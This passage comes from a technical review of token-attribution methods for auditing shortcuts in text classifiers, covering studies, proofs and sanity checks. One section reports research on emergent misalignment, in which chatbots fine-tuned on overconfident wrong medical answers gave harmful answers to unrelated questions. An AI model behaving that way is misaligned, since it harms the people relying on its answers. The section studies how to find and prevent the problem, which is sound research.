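Wang and colleagues use attention scores in their main experiments and integrated gradients only in a comparison at the end, but later papers describe the scores in different ways. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, correctly report the use of attention, mentioning attention weights and token frequency in BERT's final layer. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) refers only to the tokens that contribute most to predictions.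 *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) groups the work with studies of one- and two-word features, separately from gradient-based methods. The confusion is understandable, since Wang and colleagues name both attention and integrated gradients in their introduction.

BERT places a marker at the start of every text and predicts the label from the marker's final embedding. Wang and colleagues take the attention that this marker pays to each token in the last layer, average it over the heads and multiply it by the probability of the predicted label. If the classifier predicts "negative", they reverse the sign. They then average over the corpus, divide each word's average by the total for all words to get I, and compute

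score = log(I) − λ / log(1 + c),

where c is the number of times the word occurs and λ sets the penalty for rare words. With λ = 4 and natural logarithms, the penalty is 5.8 for a word that occurs once and 0.9 for one that occurs 100 times. The one-off word would need an average about 135 times as high to reach the same score.

Some details of this calculation are unclear. The formula in the text divides every word's total by the same number, so it ranks words by their totals, while the pseudocode divides each total by how often that word occurs. The penalty for rare words makes more sense with the second version. Reversing the sign also produces negative averages, which have no logarithm, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they handled them. Their list of the most important words in film and restaurant reviews includes "terrific", "awesome" and "excellent" but no word of criticism,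 so the ranking may have left out cues for the negative label.

The top 50 words also depend on λ, although Wang and colleagues call their method "not very sensitive" to it. The lists for λ = 8 and λ = 10 overlap by 92%, but those for λ = 4 and λ = 10 overlap by only 56%, so 22 of the 50 words change.

After scoring, they ran the same classifier on a second dataset and looked for words that ranked high on one dataset and low on the other. This step cannot separate shortcuts from legitimate words specific to one subject, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews. So they replaced each remaining candidate with synonyms and kept it only if the classifier's accuracy changed enough. In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive.

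To check the results, Wang and colleagues showed each word to three crowdworkers, together with sample sentences, and asked whether the word determined the sentiment. Words that did not determine it counted as true shortcuts. The share of true shortcuts among the top 50 words rose with each step:

| Dataset | Attention scores only | After comparing datasets | After the synonym test |
|---|---|---|---|
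| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurant and other reviews (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

These percentages measure whether crowdworkers thought a word belonged to the task, not whether the classifier relies on it. "Tuesday" would count as a true shortcut because the word doesn't determine a review's sentiment, even if the classifier ignored it. A random list of neutral words might also score well, and Wang and colleagues don't report that baseline. Only the synonym test provides evidence that the classifier relies on the words.

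Wang and colleagues describe training classifiers on film reviews and on Amazon reviews, but none on Yelp reviews. The "shortcuts" they report for Yelp, including "burgers", "patio" and "donuts", seem to be words that the film classifier attended to when applied to Yelp reviews. The classifier cannot have learned them from Yelp's labels, so they are weak evidence of flaws in Yelp as training data.

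Replacing attention with integrated gradients changed the results only slightly. After all three steps, the share of true shortcuts among the top 50 rose from 32% to 34% for film reviews and from 56% to 60% for Yelp. This could mean that both methods find the same important words, or that the later steps do most of the filtering and would work with a cruder ranking. Running the later steps on a ranking by word frequency would help distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

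A firmer test used a set of 17,629 biographies of surgeons and other physicians. Earlier researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from it, so that gendered words would predict the occupation, and had listed the words that a sound classifier should ignore. Twelve of these words occurred in the evaluation data. Six of them, including "she" and "his", were among the method's top ten words, and nine were among the top 50. The method may have missed the other three, or the classifier may not have depended on them.

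Finally, Wang and colleagues masked the confirmed shortcuts and retrained the classifiers. A classifier trained on kitchen reviews improved from 71.5% to 72.8% on film reviews, and most other transfers between datasets changed by less than half a point. In the biographies, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9, because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4% while accuracy for men fell only from 94.0% to 93.3%. These losses support the claim that the classifier relied on gendered words, since masking them would be expected to lower accuracy if they had been helping it.

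### Giveaway words in hospital notes

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, wanted to predict from clinical notes whether a patient would go home the day after spine surgery. They already suspected that notes written on the day of surgery might contain "anticipate discharge tomorrow" or the abbreviation "dc", in which case the model would only have to repeat what the doctors had decided. The data covered 1,956 hospital stays, of which 438 ended the day after surgery.

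The team fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on medical text, and computed SHAP values for the training notes. It averaged the absolute values for each token and flagged only tokens that had among the highest averages and were also on a prepared list of discharge-related terms, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow". It then masked the flagged tokens in the training notes, left the test notes unchanged, and retrained the same model.

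| Result on the test notes | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of next-day discharges found (recall) | 68% | 57% |
| Share of predicted discharges that were correct (precision) | 61% | 66% |
| Ranking of patients (AUROC; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Error of the probabilities (Brier score; 0 is perfect) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The retrained model predicted discharge more cautiously, and its probabilities were more accurate. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that it relied less on the giveaway words. That is plausible, but masking any set of common words might have made the model more cautious, and they acknowledge that they did not mask random tokens for comparison. They report one figure per model, without confidence intervals, so some of the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

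It is also unclear what SHAP added. The audit could flag only tokens on a predefined word list, and Cho and colleagues don't report which high-scoring tokens were not on it. They also did not compare their method with the simpler approach of masking every word on the list without computing scores, so their result is stronger evidence for removing discharge terms than for using SHAP to find them.

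A prepared list keeps the auditor from spending time on full stops, but it also misses cues that nobody expected. The selection of the notes may have created one. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the team kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, the team says it excluded notes from the day before discharge onwards, which would let in notes from several days after surgery. A phrase like "postoperative day 3" would then reveal a long stay, and no list of discharge terms would catch it. Elsewhere the team says all its notes came from the day of surgery, so this may not have happened, but the audit was not set up to detect it.

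Masking a word may also leave its meaning recoverable from the words around it. In an example from Cho and colleagues, the audit masks "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" but leaves "Likely home", from which a language model can easily guess the rest. They concede that masking reduces such leaks but doesn't eliminate them. They also point out that some of the language is legitimate, since a doctor's plan to send a patient home may reflect how well the patient is doing.

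### Overconfident advice in training data

Fine-tuning a chatbot on narrowly flawed data can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) tried to find which training tokens cause emergent misalignment. They used 6,849 medical questions paired with fluent but wrong answers, which contained 409,330 tokens.

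This audit concerned text generators and not classifiers, and its scores measure something different from those in the other audits. They apply to tokens in the training answers and measure how much fine-tuning raised the probability that the model would write each one:

score = log p(token after fine-tuning) − log p(token before fine-tuning)

A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 scores 1.39. Masud and Parvez obtained the scores by running each answer through a Llama model with and without its fine-tuning, and later did the same with a Qwen model.

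A few tokens accounted for much of the change. In Llama, the top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total positive score. Medical terms made up 2.9% of the corpus but only 0.44% of the score held by the top 1% of tokens. Words that express certainty or play down a risk, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", made up 5.3% of the corpus and 12.9% of that score. The proportions in Qwen were similar.

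Overconfident words could have scored higher than medical terms simply because they were less predictable. Fine-tuning has more room to raise the probability of a token to which the original model gave a low probability, and the scores did correlate strongly with how improbable tokens had been (0.68 in Llama). Masud and Parvez therefore sorted the tokens into five equal groups by their probability under the original model. Within each group, they divided overconfident words' share of the top-scoring tokens by their share of all tokens. A ratio of 1 would mean that predictability fully explained the high scores of overconfident words.

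In Llama, the ratio was above 1 in all five groups, with a median of 1.86, though it was only 1.03 in one group. In Qwen, the median was 1.10, and it fell to 0.77 after further adjustment for differences between whole answers. Rarity therefore accounts for most of the pattern in Qwen but not in Llama. The word list is also broad enough to include "not", "no", "can" and "should", so some of the excess in Llama may come from ordinary negation and advice-giving rather than overconfidence.

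Masud and Parvez then tested whether the high-scoring tokens mattered. They fine-tuned smaller Llama and Qwen models on the same answers but excluded 40% of the tokens from the loss. The models still read the excluded tokens but were not trained to write them. Each trained model answered eight non-medical questions 100 times, and GPT-4o judged which answers were misaligned.

| Training | Misaligned answers, Llama | Misaligned answers, Qwen |
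|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% ignored | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scored 40% ignored | 0.4% | 0.1% |

This is the strongest check in the four audits, because the random condition shows that training on fewer tokens is not enough to prevent the bad behaviour. But the two masks matched only in the number of tokens. High-scoring tokens tend to be unlikely, and a model learns most from unlikely tokens, so the targeted mask removed much more of the training signal. As Masud and Parvez acknowledge, a fairer comparison would mask random tokens that are just as unlikely. They also trained only one model per condition, on a single kind of data.

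They argue that the targeted mask did not simply stop the model from learning. On unseen bad answers, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, was 3.7 times its level under random masking for overconfident words, but only 1.3 times for medical terms. Some of this difference was inevitable because medical terms had low scores, so the mask mostly spared them.

The experiment is also better evidence about the scores than about overconfidence. Overconfident words made up about 5% of the corpus, so they were at most 13% of the ignored tokens, even if the mask covered every one of them. Showing that overconfident wording causes the bad behaviour would require masking only those words.

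### Missed and false findings

Case reports like these can establish that something happens. For example, integrated gradients can give high scores to full stops when an auditor is looking for differences between two datasets, and a ranking of training tokens can identify a set whose removal changes a model's behaviour. The reports can also suggest candidates that nobody had thought of, which an auditor can then test. They don't show how often an audit would succeed on another dataset.

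Nobody can calculate how many shortcuts an audit of a real dataset misses, because nobody knows how many the dataset contains. Bastings and colleagues note that it is impossible to describe every conceivable shortcut. Asking people to look for them would not produce a complete list either. Du, He and colleagues (2022) warn in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* that even a carefully cleaned dataset may contain statistical patterns that people find hard to spot.

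The rate of false findings is just as hard to measure, because it requires a correct verdict on every flagged token. The biographies come closest to providing one. Nine of the top 50 words were on the list of twelve gendered words, but nobody had established whether the other 41 were shortcuts. They might be mistakes or cues that the list's compilers had not considered. For example, the method's top ten included "practices" and "reviews", which could well reflect how the biographies of surgeons and physicians differ. The share of false findings in the top 50 could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 82%. Wang and colleagues say that they have no true labels for shortcuts and that human judgements of them can be subjective.

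The four audits cannot be combined into a rate either, because they used different scores on different models and counted different things as a finding: a visible pattern, a word that crowdworkers considered irrelevant, a suspected word with a high score, and a group of words that scored high on average. Published audits are also unlikely to be a fair sample, since researchers have little to write about when an audit returns only meaningless tokens. For example, Haimes and colleagues mention the full stops only in an appendix, and their earlier workshop version describes the same attribution tool without mentioning them.

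## What mathematical results say about attribution scores

Mathematical proofs cannot provide the missing error rates either, but they show which conclusions follow from the scores alone and which need more evidence.

### Properties that hold by design

Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy completeness: a text's scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues list further properties. These also hold for both methods, provided that SHAP breaks the correlations between features:

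- If the output never depends on a token, the token's score is 0.
- If a classifier adds up the outputs of two models, its scores are the sums of their scores (linearity).
- If two tokens play interchangeable roles and have the same values, they get the same score (symmetry).

Integrated gradients is the only method with all these properties among those that follow a single path from the baseline to the text. Lundberg and Lee prove a similar result for SHAP. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values are complete, give absent features a score of zero and are consistent. Consistency means that if the classifier changes so that a token contributes at least as much as before, whatever other tokens are present, the token's score does not fall.

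Each method is therefore the only one that meets a particular list of requirements. The two methods can still give different scores for the same text, so neither uniqueness result shows which scores are correct.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes that completeness also requires the classifier to have a gradient at almost every point on the path. The original proof for integrated gradients understated this condition. For example, on the path from a baseline at (0, 0) to a text at (1, 1), the function min(x₁, x₂) has a kink at every point and therefore no gradient, so the software has to pick a slope. Either word may then get all the credit, depending on how the network computes the minimum.

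### Layer normalisation and attention break the sum

In some simple networks, the scores from gradient times input add up to the output. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) calls this property conservation and shows that two components of transformers break it.

To see why, let v₁, …, v_N be the numbers that enter some part of the network, and let F(v) be the classifier's output as a function of them. Multiply all the numbers by t. By the chain rule, at t = 1,

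dF(tv)/dt = Σᵢ vᵢ × ∂F/∂vᵢ

The right-hand side is the total of the gradient-times-input scores. If doubling the numbers in v doubles the output, the left-hand side equals F(v), so the total is correct.

Layer normalisation, which BERT applies in every layer, works differently. It subtracts the mean of the numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (vᵢ − mean) / √(ε + variance)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Without it, doubling the numbers would leave every yᵢ unchanged, so the output would not change and the scores would sum to 0. Ali and colleagues show that, with ε included, the scores before normalisation sum to only ε/(ε + variance) times their total after it. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, about 0.001% of the total remains.

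For example, suppose the numbers are 1, 0 and −1, ε is 0, and the output is the first normalised number. The output is 1.22, but the scores are 0.20, 0 and −0.20, which sum to 0.

In an attention head, the new embedding of a token is a weighted sum, y = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ now stands for the embedding of token i. The attention weights aᵢ depend on match scores qᵢ, which the head computes by multiplying two vectors derived from the embeddings. Multiplying the embeddings by t therefore multiplies each match score by t², and the weights change too. At t = 1 the rate of change is

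dy/dt = y + 2 Σᵢ aᵢ(qᵢ − q̄)vᵢ,

where q̄ is the weighted average of the match scores. The first term alone would give the correct total. The second is twice the covariance between the match scores and the embeddings, which is unlikely to be zero because the head computes the match scores from the embeddings.

Ali and colleagues propose treating the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants when computing gradients. In the example with three numbers, the scores become 0.82, 0 and 0.41, which add up to 1.22. In their tests on a film review classifier, the totals followed the output closely with this change, and the small errors probably came from constant terms in the network. On a transformer that classified images of digits, the totals of ordinary gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the output.

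The changes also improved the ranking of tokens. Ali and colleagues started with a text of only "unknown word" tokens and restored the original tokens from the highest-scored to the lowest. The probability of the correct label, averaged over this process, was 0.847 with ordinary gradient times input and 0.908 with both changes, compared with 0.664 for a random order. Changing only layer normalisation gave 0.907, so it accounted for most of the gain. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) uses the same rules for models that compare two texts.

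The corrected scores, like those of DePass, have the drawback of leaving out a token's influence on the attention weights, because both methods hold those weights fixed.

Layer normalisation can also make integrated gradients inaccurate when the baseline is all zeros. If the scaled embeddings go straight into layer normalisation, nearly all of the change in output happens while the scaling factor is just above zero, and evenly spaced steps miss it. BERT adds position information to the word embeddings before normalising, which reduces the effect if the auditor scales only the word embeddings. The auditor can detect the error with the completeness check.

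### A correct total can hide a dependence

Consider a classifier that detects negative reviews and reads the sentence "The film is not unfunny". Let x₁ be 1 if "not" is present and x₂ be 1 if "un" is present. Either one alone makes the sentence negative, but together they cancel:

f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The output is 0 for the full sentence, where "not" and "un" are both 1, and for the baseline "The film is funny", where both are 0. Removing either one from the full sentence raises the output to 1.

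For integrated gradients, the slope for x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which falls steadily from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the full sentence and so averages 0. The same holds for x₂. For SHAP, the token added first raises the output by 1 and the token added second lowers it by 1, so each token's average over the two orders is 0. Both methods give both tokens a score of 0, which satisfies completeness because the output is the same for the sentence and the baseline.

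The scores of 0 for "not" and "un" don't show that the classifier ignores them. A token the classifier ignores must score 0, but other tokens can score 0 too. Nonzero scores can also mislead an auditor. By linearity, adding f to any other classifier leaves all of that classifier's scores for this sentence unchanged, but it changes the effect of removing a token.

Gradients and single deletions do reveal the dependence here, since both give each token a score of −1, but they fail in the earlier example where either of two words is enough. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that scores for individual features cannot represent interactions between those features, and that this limitation applies equally to other methods of this kind.

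### What complete and linear scores cannot establish

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result about an auditor who wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes by up to δ, for example whether it stays flat or rises. The auditor sees the scores for one input and applies a rule to decide between two possible behaviours. The rule can be arbitrarily complicated and may involve chance.

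In this example, specificity is the probability of correctly deciding "flat" in the worst case among flat models. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly deciding "rising" in the worst case among rising models. For any attribution method that is complete and linear, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

An auditor who tosses a coin also reaches a total of 1, with 0.5 for each. The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee that the scores will do better than guessing.

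The result rests on two assumptions besides completeness and linearity. The feature must vary continuously, with a baseline that lies at least partly outside the range the auditor asks about. The set of possible models must also include models that have the behaviour in question within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

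The proof exploits the fact that completeness ties the scores to the output at the baseline, which may have little to do with behaviour near the input. With a single feature, the score has to be f(x) − f(b), where b is the baseline. Here are two models with x = 1, b = 0 and δ = 0.2, each running in straight lines between the values shown:

| Value of the feature | Output of the flat model | Output of the rising model |
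|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 (actual input) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Between 0.8 and 1.2, the first model does not respond to the feature, while the second model's output rises steeply. Both get a score of 0.4, so any rule based on the score treats them alike. Raising the first model's output at the baseline to 0.5 would change its score to 0 without affecting its behaviour near the input. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

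The theorem concerns the worst case, and ordinary models might be easier. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also analysed the simple functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, the sign of a complete and linear score differed from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. Their proof assumes that the baseline values average zero, but the stated result omits this condition.

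They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

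None of these experiments used text, and the theorem applies only indirectly to token audits. Embeddings are continuous, but a slightly altered embedding usually corresponds to no word, so an auditor is more likely to ask what happens when the baseline replaces a token. The theorem doesn't cover that question, because the range the auditor asks about then includes the baseline. The sentence with "not" and "un" shows that integrated gradients and SHAP can still fail on that question.

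The theorem also doesn't cover linear models, for which most attribution methods are accurate, or methods that are not both complete and linear, such as plain gradients and LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients correctly identify whether the output responds to a small enough change, but the auditor doesn't know how small the change has to be.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone would leave possible. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if the model is known to have low slopes and curvature, and SHAP does if the trees are known to be shallow.

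A limit on curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, also limits the error in predicting the output from the slope. Suppose the slope is 2 at the current input and changes by at most 1 for each unit of the input. Raising the input by 0.5 then raises the output by 1, give or take 0.125. If the slope can change arbitrarily fast, its current value can't be used to predict the output at that distance.

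Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data, and extend them from one explanation to any finite number, so summing scores over a corpus does not avoid the problem in general. However, they accept that the problem may matter little when people use explanations to explore data or debug code. The same applies to an auditor who treats high scores only as suggestions for what to test.

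### Testing a narrower question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that auditors decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the question is whether the output ever rises from 0 to at least ε as a feature increases by up to δ. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, any such rise keeps it above 0 over a stretch of length ε/L or more. A randomly chosen test value falls in that stretch with a probability of at least ε/(Lδ), so n random tests all miss it with a probability of at most

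(1 − ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, eleven tests detect the rise with a probability above 91%, and they never detect a rise if the output stays at 0. The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features and similar settings, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs.

Questions about tokens can take much less computation to answer. The auditor can find out whether deleting "7/10" changes a prediction by running the classifier once more. In a text of 200 tokens, testing the deletion of each token takes 200 runs, and testing each pair takes another 19,900. Larger combinations soon become too numerous to test them all, so attribution scores can still help the auditor choose which ones to try.

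### Agreement and validity

Direct tests depend on what takes the place of the removed token. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this issue into their definition of faithfulness. They work at Guide Labs, which trains language models designed to be interpretable. By their definition, scores are faithful for a given model, a given set of interventions and a tolerance ξ if they meet two conditions:

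- Agreement: the change predicted from the scores differs from the observed change by at most ξ for every intervention in the set.
- Validity: the model was trained on the kind of altered input that the interventions produce, or its training explicitly prepared it for them.

In "The film is not unfunny", removing either "not" or "un" raises the output by 1, but removing both leaves it unchanged. No pair of scores predicts all three results correctly. Scores of 0 are right only for removing both tokens, while scores of −1 are right for the single removals but add up to a predicted increase of 2 for removing both. The best compromise is −1/3 for each token, which is wrong by 2/3 for every removal. A claim that scores are faithful therefore has to specify which interventions it covers.

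Validity matters because a classifier may react to the strangeness of an altered text as well as to the missing token. Madsen and colleagues regard zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks as unfamiliar inputs for ordinary models. Applied to a BERT classifier, their condition gives the following results:

| Replacement | In BERT's original training? | In ordinary fine-tuning? | In fine-tuning with random masking? |
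|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | No | No | No |
| Visible padding inside a text | No | No | No |
| [MASK] for a few tokens | Yes | No | Yes |
| [MASK] for every token | Practically never | No | Only if masking rates reach 100% |

Padding fails because training software normally puts it at the end of short texts and hides it from the other tokens. Madsen and colleagues solve the problem for their own text generator by masking each token with a probability that varies between 0 and 1 during training, so the model learns to handle anything from a complete text to one of only [MASK] tokens. They note that earlier work used masking in fine-tuning for the same purpose.

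Random masking means SHAP can meet the condition, since its partial texts then contain only ordinary tokens and [MASK]. The condition is harder to meet for integrated gradients, because they also use embeddings partway between a word and [MASK], which masking alone never produces.

An input unlike the training data does not necessarily give a misleading result. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated in 2016 that scaled-down inputs can reveal a network's behaviour even when they are unlike the training data. In 2017, they warned that the mixtures of text and baseline used for Shapley values might distort the scores, because these mixtures could differ greatly from anything in training. They did not test either idea directly.

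Even a replacement token that the classifier saw during fine-tuning may not be neutral. If ratings are masked mainly in positive reviews, the classifier can learn to associate [MASK] with praise. The masking therefore has to be independent of the label.

Fine-tuning with masks also produces a different classifier. This is a drawback when auditing a classifier already in use, because the new one may rely on different words, but an auditor comparing two datasets can train with masks from the start.

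## Tests with random labels, retrained models and reworded texts

A high score on a full stop may come from the data, the classifier or the attribution method, and control experiments help to identify which. An experimenter can assign labels at random, so that no token carries information about them. If the scores still follow a pattern, the pattern comes from the method or the classifier. The experimenter can also keep the data fixed and change something that should not matter, such as the random seed for training. If the scores change a lot, they depend on more than the data.

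In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested attribution methods on image networks trained with randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled training labels but were no more accurate than chance on new images. Integrated gradients still outlined the handwritten digits in the test images, and Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake the result for a genuine explanation.

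### Scores on texts without any signal

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, ran a similar control on text. They generated three artificial datasets of 20-token texts with random labels:

- random mixtures of "table", "the" and full stops
- random mixtures of full stops and commas
- a set of different punctuation marks, each used once per text, in random order

Each dataset had 8,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing. The team fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a newer and somewhat larger model, with ten random seeds each. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance. The team then applied six attribution methods to the test texts and recorded the highest-scoring token in each text. Since no token or position is related to the label, the top scores should be spread evenly if neither the method nor the model is biased.

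All three of the team's bias measures use the Jensen-Shannon distance between two distributions P and Q:

JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) ), with M = (P + Q)/2

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For example, if full stops had the top score in 70% of texts and commas in 30%, the distance from an even split would be 0.17. The measures are:

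- **Aggregate bias:** the distance between the top tokens, pooled over ten seeds, and an even spread.
- **Consistency:** the average distance between two seeds. A low value means that the seeds agree.
- **Method bias:** the average distance between one method's pooled results and those of the other five.

The team computed each measure once for positions and once for tokens. This table shows the aggregate bias for positions, with BERT first and ModernBERT second:

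| Method | "table", "the", full stop | Full stop, comma | Various punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.23 / 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.24 / 0.03 |
| Gradient | 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.23 / 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.31 / 0.09 |

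And this one shows the aggregate bias for tokens:

| Method | "table", "the", full stop | Full stop, comma | Various punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.20 / 0.23 |
| Gradient | 0.04 / 0.30 | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.34 / 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.02 / 0.16 | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 / 0.14 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.18 |
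| Integrated gradients times input | 0.12 / 0.21 | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.21 |

The usual formula for integrated gradients already multiplies the average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so the row without "times input" probably shows the average gradient alone.

Plain gradients had the strongest position bias in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. With ModernBERT and texts made up of full stops and commas, the top score tended to fall on the first token. The distance of 0.66 is about what would result if the first token scored highest in three quarters of the texts and the other positions shared the rest equally. With BERT, position bias mostly appeared towards the end of the texts. An auditor therefore can't correct for the position bias of gradients without knowing which model produced them.

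In the same ModernBERT example, integrated gradients gave the top score to full stops more often than to commas, but this preference was much weaker. A distance of 0.10 means that full stops came top in roughly 62% of texts instead of 50%. With BERT, the split was almost even. Overall, ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, but more token bias in 15.

To rule out sampling noise, Kamp and colleagues simulated ten models that pick their top positions at random, computed the average distance between them, and repeated this a thousand times. The real distances between seeds were significantly larger than the simulated ones for every combination of model, method and dataset. This shows that individual classifiers have position preferences that persist over 1,000 texts, but not that the ten classifiers share them. If all ten always gave the top score to the first token,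 the distance between seeds would be 0 and the test would not detect their shared preference.

The aggregate bias is better evidence of a shared preference, although ten seeds are few. Suppose each seed had its own independent preferences and two seeds typically differed by 0.2, close to the average in the experiment. A rough calculation shows that pooling ten such seeds would still leave a distance of about 0.04 from an even spread. Most of BERT's token biases on the first two datasets are no larger than that, and the 0.10 for full stops is not far above it. The position bias of gradients is too large for this explanation.

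In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the other five also had the largest aggregate bias for positions, and in four it had the largest for tokens. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an outlying explanation is more likely to be biased. The result partly follows from the measures themselves, because when most methods are close to an even spread, the one farthest from it will usually be farthest from the others too.

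### What failed classifiers reveal about accurate ones

The artificial texts show where the top scores fall when the classifier has learned nothing useful. In an accurate classifier, real evidence may outweigh such biases.

The experiment also can't fully separate bias in the method from bias in the model. The output of a classifier that performs at chance may still depend more on the first token than on the others, even though that token doesn't help it classify. High gradients on the first token would then be correct. Kamp and colleagues attribute some of the bias to the methods because different methods give different results for the same model. But the methods measure different things, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong.

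The team therefore repeated the test with accurate classifiers that detected whether natural texts about topics such as climate change and traffic described causes and effects. Both models scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy that ranges from 0 to 1. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the team included all six orders. Every sentence came first, second and third equally often, so without position bias the top token would fall in each position a third of the time.

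Most of the position biases were small. With BERT, the top token was somewhat more likely to be in the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. ModernBERT had almost no position bias in non-causal texts (0.01 to 0.03). In causal texts, its bias ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with Partition SHAP. A bias of 0.11 would result if one place had the top token about 46% of the time. Dividing a text into only three places hides any preference within a sentence, such as for its final full stop.

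LIME's top tokens for BERT were mostly causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken". Integrated gradients with ModernBERT also highlighted punctuation, determiners and topic words. In general, the methods highlighted punctuation and function words more often in non-causal texts, which had no causal verbs.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, isolated the effect of the training seed on explanations. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on ten-word sentences that contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other, and selected 100 equally accurate classifiers that differed only in their seeds. They scored the tokens with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the tokens. Nearly all the relevance fell on the name, and the scores from different seeds were almost perfectly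 correlated.

They then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The task remained perfectly learnable. In that class, the highest average scores seemed to fall on words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. The average correlation between one classifier's scores and the mean of the others was still about 0.7. Classifiers trained with different seeds can therefore produce similar rankings even when no word in the text identifies its class.

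Something similar could happen when an auditor compares two datasets. If a phrase is common in the first but absent from the second, a classifier can recognise entries from the second by its absence. The scores for those entries may then shift towards the end of the text, where there is usually a full stop.

### Classifiers that differ only in their seeds

The random seed determines the starting weights of the classifier's output layers and often the order of the training texts. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, measured how much the starting weights matter. They fine-tuned four BERT-family models twice on each of four datasets, using different starting weights each time. The two versions gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the texts.

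For these texts, the team took the highest-scored quarter of tokens under each version and divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one. If two lists of eight tokens have six in common, for example, the overlap is 6/10, or 60%. Random lists would overlap by about 14%. The team also compared each trained classifier with a copy that had random weights in its output layers:

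| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and copy with random output layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies of the text) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

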